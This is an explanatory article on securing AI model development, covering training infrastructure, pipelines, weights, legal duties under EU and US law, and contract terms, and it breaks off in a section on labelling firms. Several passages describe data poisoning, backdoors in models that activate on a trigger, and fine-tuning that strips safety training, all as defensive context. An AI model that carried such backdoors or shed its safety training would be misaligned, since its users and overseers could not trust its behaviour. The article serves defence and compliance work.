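# Security requirements for building AI models: infrastructure, training pipelines and data science work

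## What an organisation has to protect when it builds AI models

Security requirements for building AI models are checkable conditions that an organisation's systems and processes must meet to count as secure enough. They apply to the computing clusters used for training, the training pipeline (the automated steps that turn raw data into a trained model), and the data science workflow (the exploratory, largely manual work of finding, cleaning and analysing data and trying out models).

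A handful of laboratories train the largest models from scratch. Their most valuable possession is usually their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who has the file can run the model. Far more companies fine-tune, which means they continue training someone else's model on a smaller set of their own examples. If that model is free to download, exposure of the customer records used in training is usually a greater risk to the company than theft of its weights.

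### One project, from first data to retraining

An insurer that wants a language model to sort incoming claims letters by type and urgency might download a model with public weights and fine-tune it on old letters. *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), divides such a project into nine stages and puts planning first, because omissions there cause problems in later stages. If nobody plans access controls for the model file, for example, an intruder on the server can copy it. For the insurer, planning means deciding which letters the project may use, where the training will run and who may approve a release.

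Then a data engineer writes programs that copy several years of letters from the claims database into the project's own storage. Clerks or outside contractors mark each letter "urgent" or "routine" in a labelling tool. The project now holds names, addresses and medical details, plus labels that cost money to produce. It should also hold a record of each dataset's provenance, meaning its origin and history. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of attacks on model-building systems, lists labelling as a way for attackers to steal information and to bias the labels.

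The data scientist explores the letters in a notebook, an interactive document that runs code and shows the results beside it. To reach the storage, the notebook needs a secret, which is a password, key or token that gives access to a system. An experiment tracker records the settings and score of every attempt. According to the survey, notebooks and trackers often run with permissions broad enough for an intruder to take data or plant hidden behaviour in a model. OpenSSF adds that data scientists, on average, know much less about security than conventional software developers.

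Once an approach works, an engineer rebuilds it as a pipeline and sends it to a cluster. The insurer rents its cluster, while a large laboratory may own one. A job scheduler assigns machines to each task, and platform administrators hold accounts that reach nearly everything. The assets here include the training code, the hyperparameters (settings people choose before training starts) and the computing time. Outside software libraries run on the same machines. *3. Development-time threats*, from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community that publishes free security guidance, warns that a malicious library there can reach the training data and the weights. The obvious way to steal either is then through egress, the network traffic that leaves a protected environment.

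During training, the pipeline saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, so that the run can resume after a crash. A late checkpoint may be nearly as good as the final model. An organisation that protects only the final model therefore leaves usable copies exposed in its storage and backups.

Next, a tester tries the model on letters that the team kept out of training, and a reviewer approves or rejects it. The decision goes into the model registry, which records each model version, its origin and its approval status. A release program then copies the approved version to the machines that the claims staff use. Machine learning operations, or MLOps, is the set of practices and tools for releasing, running, monitoring and retraining models.

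Some months later the letters have changed, perhaps because the insurer sells a new kind of policy, and the model sorts them less well. The pipeline then retrains the model on fresh data, in some organisations automatically. Each run can let in bad data, and OpenSSF points out that frequent retraining leaves people little opportunity to review the result.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

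The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reproduces the standard legal definitions of confidentiality, integrity and availability in its glossary entry for *information security*. Confidentiality means preserving authorised restrictions on access and disclosure. Integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction of information. Availability means ensuring timely and reliable access to and use of information.

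Fireworks, an AI infrastructure company with more than 10,000 customers, had two breaches of confidentiality in October 2026. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reported that thieves first took account information and secrets. Later that month, criminals attacked a cloud provider hosting the company's research and development machines. Through the provider they reached those machines, ran their own workload and gained access to datasets and billing records. Notion, which makes workplace software, announced that the breaches had affected some of its own customers.

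An integrity failure can be much harder to notice. If an intruder gets into the insurer's registry and changes one entry from "rejected" to "approved", the release program will work as intended and put a tampered model into service. Nothing will have leaked or stopped working. The integrity failure most specific to this field is data poisoning, the insertion of harmful examples into training data to change how the model behaves.

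ShadowRay, a weakness in deployments of Ray, is an example of a threat to availability. Ray is a program that spreads AI jobs across many machines, and the deployments had inadequate authentication. *Towards Secure MLOps* recounts how attackers used the weakness to seize computing power in September 2023. Owners cannot use computing power that attackers have taken, even if every machine is switched on. The same weakness also let the attackers take data.

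OWASP's *1. General controls* lists AI-specific assets, including data, weights, hyperparameters and experiment records. It leaves out ordinary assets such as passwords because other guidance covers them. An organisation needs both kinds on one list, since an intruder will use whichever is easier to reach.

| Asset | If it leaks | If someone alters it | If it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, validation and test data, with labels | Personal data and business secrets escape | The model learns the wrong thing, or a test misses it | Retraining stops, and so does any inquiry into the old model |
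| Notebooks and experiment records | Data samples, secrets and unpublished methods escape | The team picks the wrong model | The team repeats old work |
| Code, settings and libraries | Competitors can copy the method | Hostile code runs beside the data | The pipeline stops |
| Weights and checkpoints | Outsiders can run the model | Hidden behaviour reaches users | The owner pays for training again |
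| Registry entries | Outsiders learn which version runs where | A rejected model goes into service | Nobody knows which version to restore |
| Secrets | An outsider has the owner's access | Jobs fail or connect to the wrong system | Jobs cannot start |
| Computing clusters | Intruders can read the data and weights on them | Tampered machines can produce tampered models | Training stops |
| Logs | Intruders learn how the system works | A break-in goes unnoticed | The organisation cannot show what happened |

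### Requirement, control and evidence

The tampered registry entry suggests a requirement for the insurer: *every file needed to run the released model is identical to the one the reviewer approved.* The requirement covers every file because, as OWASP explains, a working model needs more than its weights. It also needs configuration files, the code that runs it and the vocabulary files that turn text into numbers, and a change to any of them can do harm.

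A control is a technical or organisational measure that meets a requirement. Here, the approval step computes a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all. It stores the hashes where nobody can edit them through the registry. The release program recomputes the hashes and rejects any file whose hash does not match the stored one.

Evidence is a record that shows the control exists and works. The insurer's log of hash comparisons for each release would show only that the program ran. Better evidence would include a dated record of a test in which an engineer deliberately altered one file and the release program refused it.

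Published guidance often fails to separate security requirements from the controls used to meet them. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, from the American research organisation RAND, tells developers to "verify model code and test datasets for tampering during testing". RAND gives a reason for this control but does not state what must be true after the check, so two auditors could disagree about whether a company had done enough. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, obliges developers to release hashes for the model components they pass on. The underlying requirement is that recipients can tell whether a component is authentic, and a digital signature might meet it just as well.

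Keeping requirements separate from controls also exposes a gap that a list of controls would miss. If an administrator copies a model to the server by hand, the hash check still works but the requirement is no longer met. An organisation would therefore benefit from a requirements register, a single list of its security requirements, each with its source, control, evidence and owner.

### What differs from ordinary software

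A matching hash proves only that a file is the one the reviewer approved. The file may already have been unsound when the reviewer approved it, and this is unusually hard to check for a trained model.

Protecting a model is difficult partly because its behaviour depends on data as well as code. NIST's guidance for model developers, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), describes a blurring of the traditional boundary between the two. At the insurer, a colleague must review any change a programmer makes to the claims software. A clerk who relabels two thousand letters may change the model's behaviour just as much, but few companies would think to review the relabelling.

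The data also has to be real. Programmers can usually test ordinary software on invented records and leave the genuine ones in the live system. OWASP observes that in AI work the sensitive data typically sits in the development environment. A rule that only separates development from production can therefore end up protecting production while the sensitive data is in development. Exploratory work also makes it hard to apply least privilege, the rule that each person or program gets only the access its task needs. The insurer's data scientist cannot know whether a postcode or a doctor's note helps to predict urgency before looking at both. Applying the rule strictly stops the work, but applying it loosely can give one notebook access to the whole claims archive.

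Reviewers cannot read a finished model's weights line by line as they would source code, because the weights are a very large file of numbers. Booth and colleagues warn that some models are too complex to inspect thoroughly with ease. Reviewers instead test the model's behaviour and use tools meant to explain its decisions. OpenSSF considers these tools limited at revealing backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only when the model receives a particular signal.

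A team that suspects tampering can't easily check a model by rebuilding it and comparing the two. That works for some ordinary programs, but OpenSSF notes that running a training pipeline again is unlikely to produce the same model, and expects that tests will often have to accept an approximate match. A small malicious change could go unnoticed among the expected differences. ETSI acknowledges that poisoned data is likely to be discovered only after training, if at all. It says developers should record where and when they got each piece of public data, so that if poisoning is reported they can at least find out whether they used the affected data.

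OWASP advises organisations to extend their existing security framework to AI development rather than create a separate one. The incidents above support that advice. According to the published accounts, the attackers at Fireworks came in through a supplier and the ShadowRay attackers through poor authentication, and neither route is specific to machine learning. AI differs most from other software on integrity, where the usual remedies of reading the code and rebuilding the program are least effective. Booth and colleagues advise organisations to apply normal secure practice wherever it fits and to document the parts it does not cover.

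### Where the security of model building ends

Suppose the insurer's model marks an urgent letter as routine. The claims clerk sees the same mistake whatever caused it. The model may simply be wrong, which is a question of the safety and quality of its outputs. OWASP counts this among risks *by* AI, as opposed to risks *to* AI. The sender may instead have worded the letter to mislead the model, which is an attack on a model already in service. Or someone may have altered the labels in the training data months earlier, in which case the security of model building has failed.

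OWASP's *0. AI Security Overview* classifies threats by how the attacker gets in. Development-time threats arise while people obtain data and train or acquire the model. Input threats come through ordinary use of the finished model. Other runtime threats are attacks on the running system by another route, such as stealing what users type. The guidance from Booth and colleagues covers only the development stage, including data sourcing, training, fine-tuning, evaluation and the integration of models into other software. It leaves out deployment and operation.

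The boundary is useful for dividing up work, but attackers can cross it. Someone who steals the weights can practise input attacks on their own copy, where the owner can't detect them. Retraining lets attackers cross in the other direction. If the insurer trains each new version on last month's letters, anyone who can write to the insurer can put text into its training data.

### Developers, system operators and data custodians

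ETSI's standard names the parties who share this work. A developer creates or adapts a model or an AI system. The insurer is a developer because it adapts the model it downloaded, and so is the laboratory that made that model. A system operator is responsible for deploying or maintaining a model within its infrastructure. A data custodian controls permissions and integrity for the data a model relies on, and sets the rules for its use.

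One organisation can hold several of these roles, and the insurer holds all of them. It would still be wise to divide them between departments, with the data science team as developer, the IT department as system operator and the claims department as custodian of the letters. Otherwise the people who want the data also decide whether they may have it. ETSI allows for a custodian within the developer's own organisation and requires the developer to include the custodian in discussions of what data the system needs.

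The company that rents out the training cluster fits none of these definitions well. It doesn't adapt the model, deploy it or set the rules for the letters, yet its administrators may be able to access the model and all the letters. ETSI deals with cloud providers indirectly, by recommending that developers and system operators sign contracts that support the standard's security provisions. OWASP's advice is more demanding. It says that an organisation that cannot operate a control itself should require the supplier to do so and verify the supplier's evidence.

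## Requirements that come from law

Under data protection law, the company that rents the cluster to the insurer is a processor, meaning it handles personal data on another's behalf. The insurer is the controller, meaning it decides why and how to use the data. Both have security duties by statute, even if their contract doesn't mention them.

Legal duties to secure AI development arise from the data a project uses, the purpose of the finished system, or the amount of computing used to build the model. One project can have duties from all three sources. The duties most likely to affect a company may come from laws that don't have "AI" in their titles.

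### Duties that come with the data

Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires controllers and processors to ensure "a level of security appropriate to the risk" (quoted from GDPR.eu's *General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)*). They must consider the state of the art, the cost, the nature and purpose of the processing, and how likely and how severe any harm to people would be. The article suggests measures such as encryption, restoring data after an incident, and pseudonymisation, which means replacing names with codes that can be reversed only with separately held information. The UK kept the same wording in its own *Article 32 Security of processing*.

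Article 32 doesn't mention AI, but it applies here because copying letters out of the claims database, labelling them, opening them in a notebook and training on them are all processing. The duty begins when the data engineer makes the first copy, before there is a model. Advisera's *Security of processing* reprints the article's list of risks to guard against: destruction, loss, alteration, and unauthorised disclosure or access. Because the list includes alteration, an organisation that lets outsiders tamper with labels on customers' letters could be in breach even if nothing leaks.

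Whether the article covers model weights is harder to decide. Language models can memorise passages from their training data. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Regulators have to judge case by case how likely it is that someone could extract the data. Until the insurer has tested how likely this is for its own model, it would be prudent to protect the checkpoints as carefully as the letters.

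Health and finance have further rules. In the US, the HIPAA Security Rule applies to health insurers, most healthcare providers and the contractors who handle patient data for them. It requires them to protect electronic health information against "reasonably anticipated" threats, and the Department of Health and Human Services enforces it. The rule covers a health insurer's claims letters but generally not a car insurer's, even when both contain the same doctors' notes.

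EU banks and insurers have had to comply with the Digital Operational Resilience Act since January 2025. It requires a "sound, comprehensive and well-documented" framework for managing technology risk, which would cover a training cluster. Financial supervisors enforce the act. Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks* reports that a top New York regulator has told banks and insurers that the launch of powerful new AI models can require them to update their risk assessments.

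### Duties that come with the use

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which are of two kinds. The first is stand-alone systems in listed fields. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples. The second is AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

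Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". The provider must meet this requirement. The provider is whoever develops the system or has it developed, then sells it or puts it into service under its own name. National market surveillance authorities enforce the requirement.

Article 15 names attacks specific to machine learning, which the GDPR does not. Where appropriate, the provider must have "measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" them. Two of these attacks, data poisoning and tampering with pre-trained components, happen during development. A downloaded model is a pre-trained component, so a provider could not excuse a planted backdoor simply by saying that someone else trained the model.

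The insurer's letter-sorting model is probably not high-risk, but the Act's high-risk list includes systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. If the insurer reused its fine-tuned model to help price health policies, Article 15 would apply, even if the weights, the cluster and the staff stayed the same.

It would not apply yet, however. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, an announcement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments were in force by 29 July 2026 and that they extend the legal basis for using personal data to detect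 bias. A company that relies on this extension will probably hold more sensitive data in its development environment, and Article 32 of the GDPR will cover that data from the start.

### Duties that come with the size of the model

Some duties apply only to very large models, whatever their use. The AI Act defines a class of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" and presumes that a model belongs to it if training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 55 requires providers of these models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, which includes the cluster and the building that houses it. The European Commission enforces the article through its AI Office.

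Article 55 does not define "adequate". The main attempt to do so is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission received in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the code is voluntary and that providers may demonstrate compliance by other appropriate methods. Article 55 lets providers rely on a code of practice until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, and those who follow neither must show the Commission an adequate alternative. Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025, which left it subject to the Act but with one fewer way to prove compliance.

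The Institute notes that following the Code's copyright chapter does not guarantee compliance with copyright law, because the courts have the last word. The same reasoning applies to security. But the Code does give signatories a much more definite list of things to do, including specific measures for weights. A signatory must keep security controls in place until it publishes or retires the model. It must also give the AI Office an unredacted copy of its safety and security framework within five business days of confirming it, and keep records for at least ten years.

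The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can now request information, demand access to a model or order a recall. After the Council approved the Omnibus in June 2026, ComplexDiscovery, a legal technology site, noted that the delay to the high-risk rules did not change the 2 August 2026 date. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

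### California and New York

California requires the largest developers to write and follow their own security rules. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a broadly capable model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A "large" frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue.

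Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. One of the ten subjects the framework must cover is the developer's "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders. The statute sets no minimum standard for those practices. If a developer fails to follow its own framework, the state's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

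This gives developers a reason to promise little. A commitment to two-person approval for every copy of the weights is easier to breach than a commitment to "industry-leading protection", and a breach is easier to prosecute. A developer can also lawfully lower its standard if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The ban on materially misleading statements limits this somewhat, but it would not prohibit an honest, modest promise.

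A laboratory has to report unauthorised access to weights as a "critical safety incident" only if the access results in death or bodily injury. If spies copied its best model and nobody had yet been harmed, the theft alone would not trigger a report. The security clause does not mention training data or code, so the framework has to cover them only as far as the security of the weights depends on them.

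New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses almost the same definitions as California's law and the same clause on weights. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the amendment that gave the act its present form, differs in a few ways that matter for security. The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject. Developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the act, and those rules could eventually make the clause on weights more specific. Accredited universities in the state are exempt when they do academic research.

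Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment to New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, as the law firm Wiley recorded in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that the registration portal for large frontier developers opened on 10 November and that the Attorney General announced an enforcement unit a week later, with hiring still under way. The unit will also police chatbot operators and other businesses whose use of AI may break state law, according to PYMNTS's *New York Creates AI Enforcement Unit as States Step Up Oversight* (2026). Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) lists Illinois's own law, SB 315, as starting in 2027.

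| Law | Who must comply | Who enforces it | Highest penalty | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 32 | Controllers and processors of personal data | National data protection authorities | €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Since May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | National market surveillance authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for most companies | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
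| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | European Commission | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| SB 53, weight security | Large frontier developers | California Attorney General | $1 million per violation | Since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, weight security | Large frontier developers active in New York | New York Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | From January 2027 |

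### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress has yet to set a general standard for AI developers, and US defence procurement law works through contracts. President Trump nevertheless signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the administration needs a court or Congress to override one.

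In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported that it would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's objection that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

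A stronger bill came under discussion in the Senate in September. It would have created a duty of care for developers of the most advanced models, let the government block unsafe releases, and also overridden state AI laws. Stan (2026) described these terms in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, when no bill text was public. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of the month. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks November's midterm elections could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

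For now, a large laboratory has to plan for current California and New York law. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so a federal statute could quickly change the requirements. The insurer has much less at stake in this dispute, because the general privacy and financial rules it follows do not target AI model development and would probably survive under the wording of the House draft.

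### Working out what "appropriate" requires

An auditor must decide what counts as "appropriate" security before checking for it. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, says there is no "one size fits all" solution and that what is appropriate depends on an organisation's circumstances. It offers a set of security outcomes as a starting point, but each organisation has to work out the rest.

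Suppose the insurer sends letters to an outside firm for labelling. The labellers need to know the request in each letter, but not who wrote it. A leak of medical details could seriously harm a customer, and software that masks names is cheap and well established. After weighing these facts, as Article 32 requires, the insurer might set this requirement: *fewer than one in a thousand letters reaches the labelling firm with a name, address or policy number still visible.* The masking program is the control, and a monthly manual check of a large random sample is the evidence.

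The law set none of these numbers, so the insurer had to choose one in a thousand itself, and a regulator might later call that careless. It also had to decide how to handle a letter describing a rare illness in a small village, which could identify its writer even with every name removed. The insurer's best protection is a written record of the reasons for its choices, dated before anything went wrong. Under Article 32, membership of an approved code of conduct or certification scheme can also help to demonstrate compliance, but only as one element.

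Deciding what is "adequate" under Article 55 requires the same exercise, but for a different harm. The insurer mainly has to consider how a leak would affect its customers, while the provider of a model with systemic risk has to consider what a thief could do to the public with the weights and which thieves might be able to steal them. Two companies with identical clusters could therefore need very different security.

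Legislators have good reason to write in general terms, because the technology changes faster than they can amend statutes. The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, before large language models existed, and Article 32 applies unchanged to a fine-tuning project. Precise figures go out of date faster, and SB 53 requires a yearly review of its own definitions, including the 10^26 threshold, because the legislature expected them to fall behind. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that a duty to take "reasonable" precautions gives the public recourse against companies that fail to protect it. The group also wants agencies to have the power to set and enforce formal standards.

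The objection is that companies don't know in advance whether they comply. A company may overspend out of caution or do too little in good faith, and it learns which only when a regulator investigates, usually after a breach, when the missing precaution looks obvious. Governor Hochul made a similar complaint about the first text of the RAISE Act, writing in a memorandum that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

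New York's amendment to the RAISE Act did little to make its security requirements more specific. The earlier text, as Americans for Responsible Innovation described it, required reasonable cybersecurity protections. The amended text requires developers to describe their practices and follow them. Developers now know what they must do because they write the requirements themselves, but the public no longer has an outside standard for judging whether those requirements are adequate. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their former level, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

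The EU's experience suggests that a better remedy is to keep the law's wording open and put the detail in standards. The EU kept "appropriate" in the statute and delayed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that one reason for postponing the high-risk duties was to give companies the necessary standards and guidelines before the duties applied. Open wording seems workable when a current standard describes what a competent organisation does, but unfair without one. The drawback is that companies can choose to do no more than the standard requires, and the standard will also go out of date.

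### When a company fine-tunes someone else's model

The insurer downloaded a model that someone else trained and changed its weights. Whether that makes it the provider of a new general-purpose model under the AI Act depends mainly on how much computing the modification used. Under the indicative threshold in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the insurer becomes a provider if the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original model.

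Suppose the original model has 8 billion weights and its maker trained it on 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). A common rule of thumb estimates the number of training operations as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. That gives about 7.2 × 10^23 operations for the original model, so the threshold of one third is 2.4 × 10^23. The insurer trains on 200,000 letters of about 500 tokens each and goes through them three times, for a total of 300 million tokens. Its fine-tuning takes about 1.4 × 10^19 operations, roughly one part in 17,000 of the threshold. Even if a regulator added the runs together, the insurer could retrain every month for a century and stay far below the threshold.

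The company often cannot find out or estimate how much computing the original model took. The guidelines then substitute a third of 10^25 operations if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 if it does not. The computing for the insurer's project is less than a two-thousandth of the lower figure.

The duties of a company that crossed the threshold would depend on the kind of model it modified. For an ordinary general-purpose model, the duties concern documentation and copyright, apply only to the modification under the guidelines, and don't include securing the weights. For a model with systemic risk, Article 55 also requires adequate security for the model and its infrastructure. This would apply to a firm that took such a model, trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, and used another 2.5 × 10^25 to modify it. Few companies apart from the large laboratories could afford such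 a training run.

The threshold is easy to calculate, but it measures risk poorly. A short fine-tuning run can remove much of a model's safety training with a tiny fraction of the compute used to train the original model, and the company that ran it would not become a provider under this test. The Commission calls the figure indicative, and its guidelines do not bind the courts, so a company that makes a small but dangerous change should not rely on the threshold alone.

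The high-risk rules also apply regardless of computing power. If the insurer builds a health-pricing system on the fine-tuned model and puts it into service under its own name, it is the provider of that system and must comply with Article 15 from December 2027. The GDPR also applies regardless of computing power, and has done so since the insurer took the first letter from the claims database.

The American state laws are less clear on this point. Under both, the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning" count toward the threshold of 10^26 operations for a frontier model, so a fine-tuned copy of a frontier model could be one too. But both define a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used" or intends to use. The more natural reading is that a company counts only its own computing, which would exclude nearly everyone who fine-tunes from the definition.

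If a court or regulator read the definition the other way, the $500 million revenue test would offer little protection, because it counts all revenue, not just revenue from AI. A large insurer or bank could exceed that threshold without having trained a model from scratch, and would then have to publish a framework for securing its unreleased weights. A company that size planning to fine-tune a very large model would be wise to first ask the original developer how much compute went into training it, and to record in its requirements register which reading of the law it relied on.

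## Requirements that come from contracts

California's and New York's laws on model weights probably don't apply to the insurer, but it can take on a similar duty by signing a contract. Suppose a haulage company runs its own injury scheme for drivers and pays the insurer to handle the claims. If their contract forbids the insurer from giving outsiders any model trained on the drivers' letters, the insurer has a legal duty to guard that model's weights, and the haulage company can sue if the insurer neglects that duty.

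Contracts can be far more specific than statutes. Article 32 of the GDPR requires "appropriate" security, while a customer can demand notice of a breach within 72 hours. But a contract normally binds only the parties that sign it. The haulage company has no agreement with the insurer's cloud host or labelling firm, so it relies on the insurer to put matching duties into its contracts with them, which lawyers call flow-down.

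Small mismatches between contracts can cause trouble. If the insurer must notify the haulage company within 72 hours of anyone in the chain discovering a breach, but the labelling firm has five days to report it to the insurer, the insurer can be in default before it learns of the breach.

### How far duties should pass down the chain

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the US government, spent 2026 drafting a clause for contracts in which a language model processes government data. The June draft had separate flow-down terms for developers, system operators, integrators and service providers. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, warned that these terms could apply to cloud hosts and fine-tuning services that have no direct contract with the government.

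PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, called the duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models. A company that downloads such a model accepts a standard licence and has nobody to negotiate with. Nvidia proposed that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the final text largely adopts this approach. The duties now flow down only to subcontractors that handle government data.

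That rule protects confidentiality better than integrity. A developer that publishes a model with a backdoor never handles the customer's data, so the duties would not apply to the developer. The company that chose the model has to check it instead.

The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the main contractor must report material violations within 72 hours. It must also show compliance through flow-down terms, records of its checks on subcontractors, and attestations (signed statements that a subcontractor has met the requirements). An attestation alone is weak evidence because the firm that signs it may be wrong about its own systems.

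### Customer security schedules

A security schedule is an annex listing the measures a supplier must take. A typical clause might read: *The supplier shall keep the customer's data separate from other customers' data, log all access to it and report any suspected incident within 72 hours.*

The insurer's IT department might apply the contract's terms to the claims database and forget the copies used for training. A pipeline that pools every customer's letters in one file breaches the promise to keep customers' data separate. To keep the promise to log access, the insurer must record who opened which letters from a data science notebook. To keep the promise to report incidents, someone must monitor the labelling tool and the experiment tracker for signs of intrusion.

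Some schedules restrict what the supplier's own staff may see. An early draft of the government clause, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), called for "eyes off" handling, under which people could read government data only when strictly necessary and had to log and justify each access. The June draft required automated processing without human review of the content. It also required logs that track activity without capturing the data.

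The June wording would make ordinary data science very difficult. A data scientist could not open twenty letters to find out why the model had misfiled them, and a training program that copied a faulty record into its error log would also breach the clause. A company facing such terms should negotiate an exception for development or use other data for exploratory work.

Both drafts also prohibited using government data to train or improve models. The insurer could turn a ban like this into a checkable requirement: *no record reaches training storage unless its owner has agreed to training.* As the control, the pipeline would look up each record's owner in a list of permissions and reject any record without a match. As evidence, an engineer could plant a forbidden test record each month and keep the log showing that the pipeline rejected it.

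### Data processing agreements and data licences

A data processing agreement sets out what a processor may do with personal data, and the GDPR makes one compulsory. Its central clause usually resembles this: *The processor shall act only on the controller's documented instructions and shall not engage another processor without authorisation.*

The insurer is the controller for its own policyholders' letters, but it is probably a processor for the haulage scheme. An instruction to handle claims doesn't obviously include training a model that the insurer will use for everyone, so the training needs separate permission. The second half of the clause covers every outside service that receives the letters, including a hosted notebook or experiment tracker. A data scientist who opens a free account and uploads a few samples may have engaged another processor without telling anyone.

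People may object to outside review even when a company considers it routine. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action in which two ChatGPT users allege that OpenAI misled them about privacy because third-party companies review conversations without users' consent.

A data licence permits a developer to use a dataset that someone else owns. If the insurer bought annotated medical reports from a publisher, the licence might read: *The licensee may use the data to train models for its own claims handling, shall not disclose it to third parties and shall destroy it when the licence ends.* To find everything it had to destroy, the insurer would need to store the reports separately, list the permitted users and record the provenance of every file made from the reports.

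The licence may also restrict the model. If the weights can reproduce passages from the reports, giving the weights to a third party might count as disclosing the data. Under the early GSA draft, the contractor kept ownership of its base model, but any version fine-tuned for the government was for the government's exclusive use and counted as its confidential information. A contractor under those terms would have to keep the fine-tuned weights confidential and store them separately from the models it offers other customers.

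### Cloud terms

Cloud contracts divide responsibility for security between the provider and the customer. A typical clause reads: *The provider is responsible for the security of the service. The customer is responsible for its credentials, configuration and content.* In practice, the provider secures the buildings, the machines and the software that keeps customers apart, while the customer manages its own accounts, secrets and access settings. If the customer leaves a store of checkpoints open to the internet, the provider has probably still met its obligations under the contract.

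The split of responsibilities between provider and customer depends on the service. A customer that rents bare machines usually has to update the operating system itself, whereas a managed training service handles those updates for the customer. The insurer should therefore record the responsible party for each control in its requirements register, because each side may assume that the other is doing the work.

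A lawsuit over the October breaches at Fireworks shows how such a division can be disputed. Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Sued Over Uber Driver Data Breach* (2026) describes a complaint by a former Uber driver who had uploaded a driving licence to Uber. The complaint alleges that Fireworks was responsible for controlling access to the cloud storage that held the data, and that an intruder got in with compromised credentials. The driver sued only Fireworks. A supplier can face claims from people it never dealt with, whatever it agreed with its customer.

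Small customers rarely get to change a large host's terms. The final GSA clause overrides conflicting commercial terms, including those a user accepts with a click, but it cannot bind a cloud company that never agreed to it. Likewise, the insurer's contract with the haulage company cannot bind the insurer's host. The insurer should read the host's standard terms before promising the haulage company anything, then either promise only what it can deliver with that host or find another host.

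### Labelling firms and the Mercor breach

Labelling agreements have to cover people as well as machines. A typical clause might read: *The supplier shall let only named, trained staff see the data, shall not copy it outside the agreed tool or subcontract the work, and shall delete each batch after delivery.* For the insurer, this means giving each labeller a separate account, switching off downloads and closing accounts when people leave the project.

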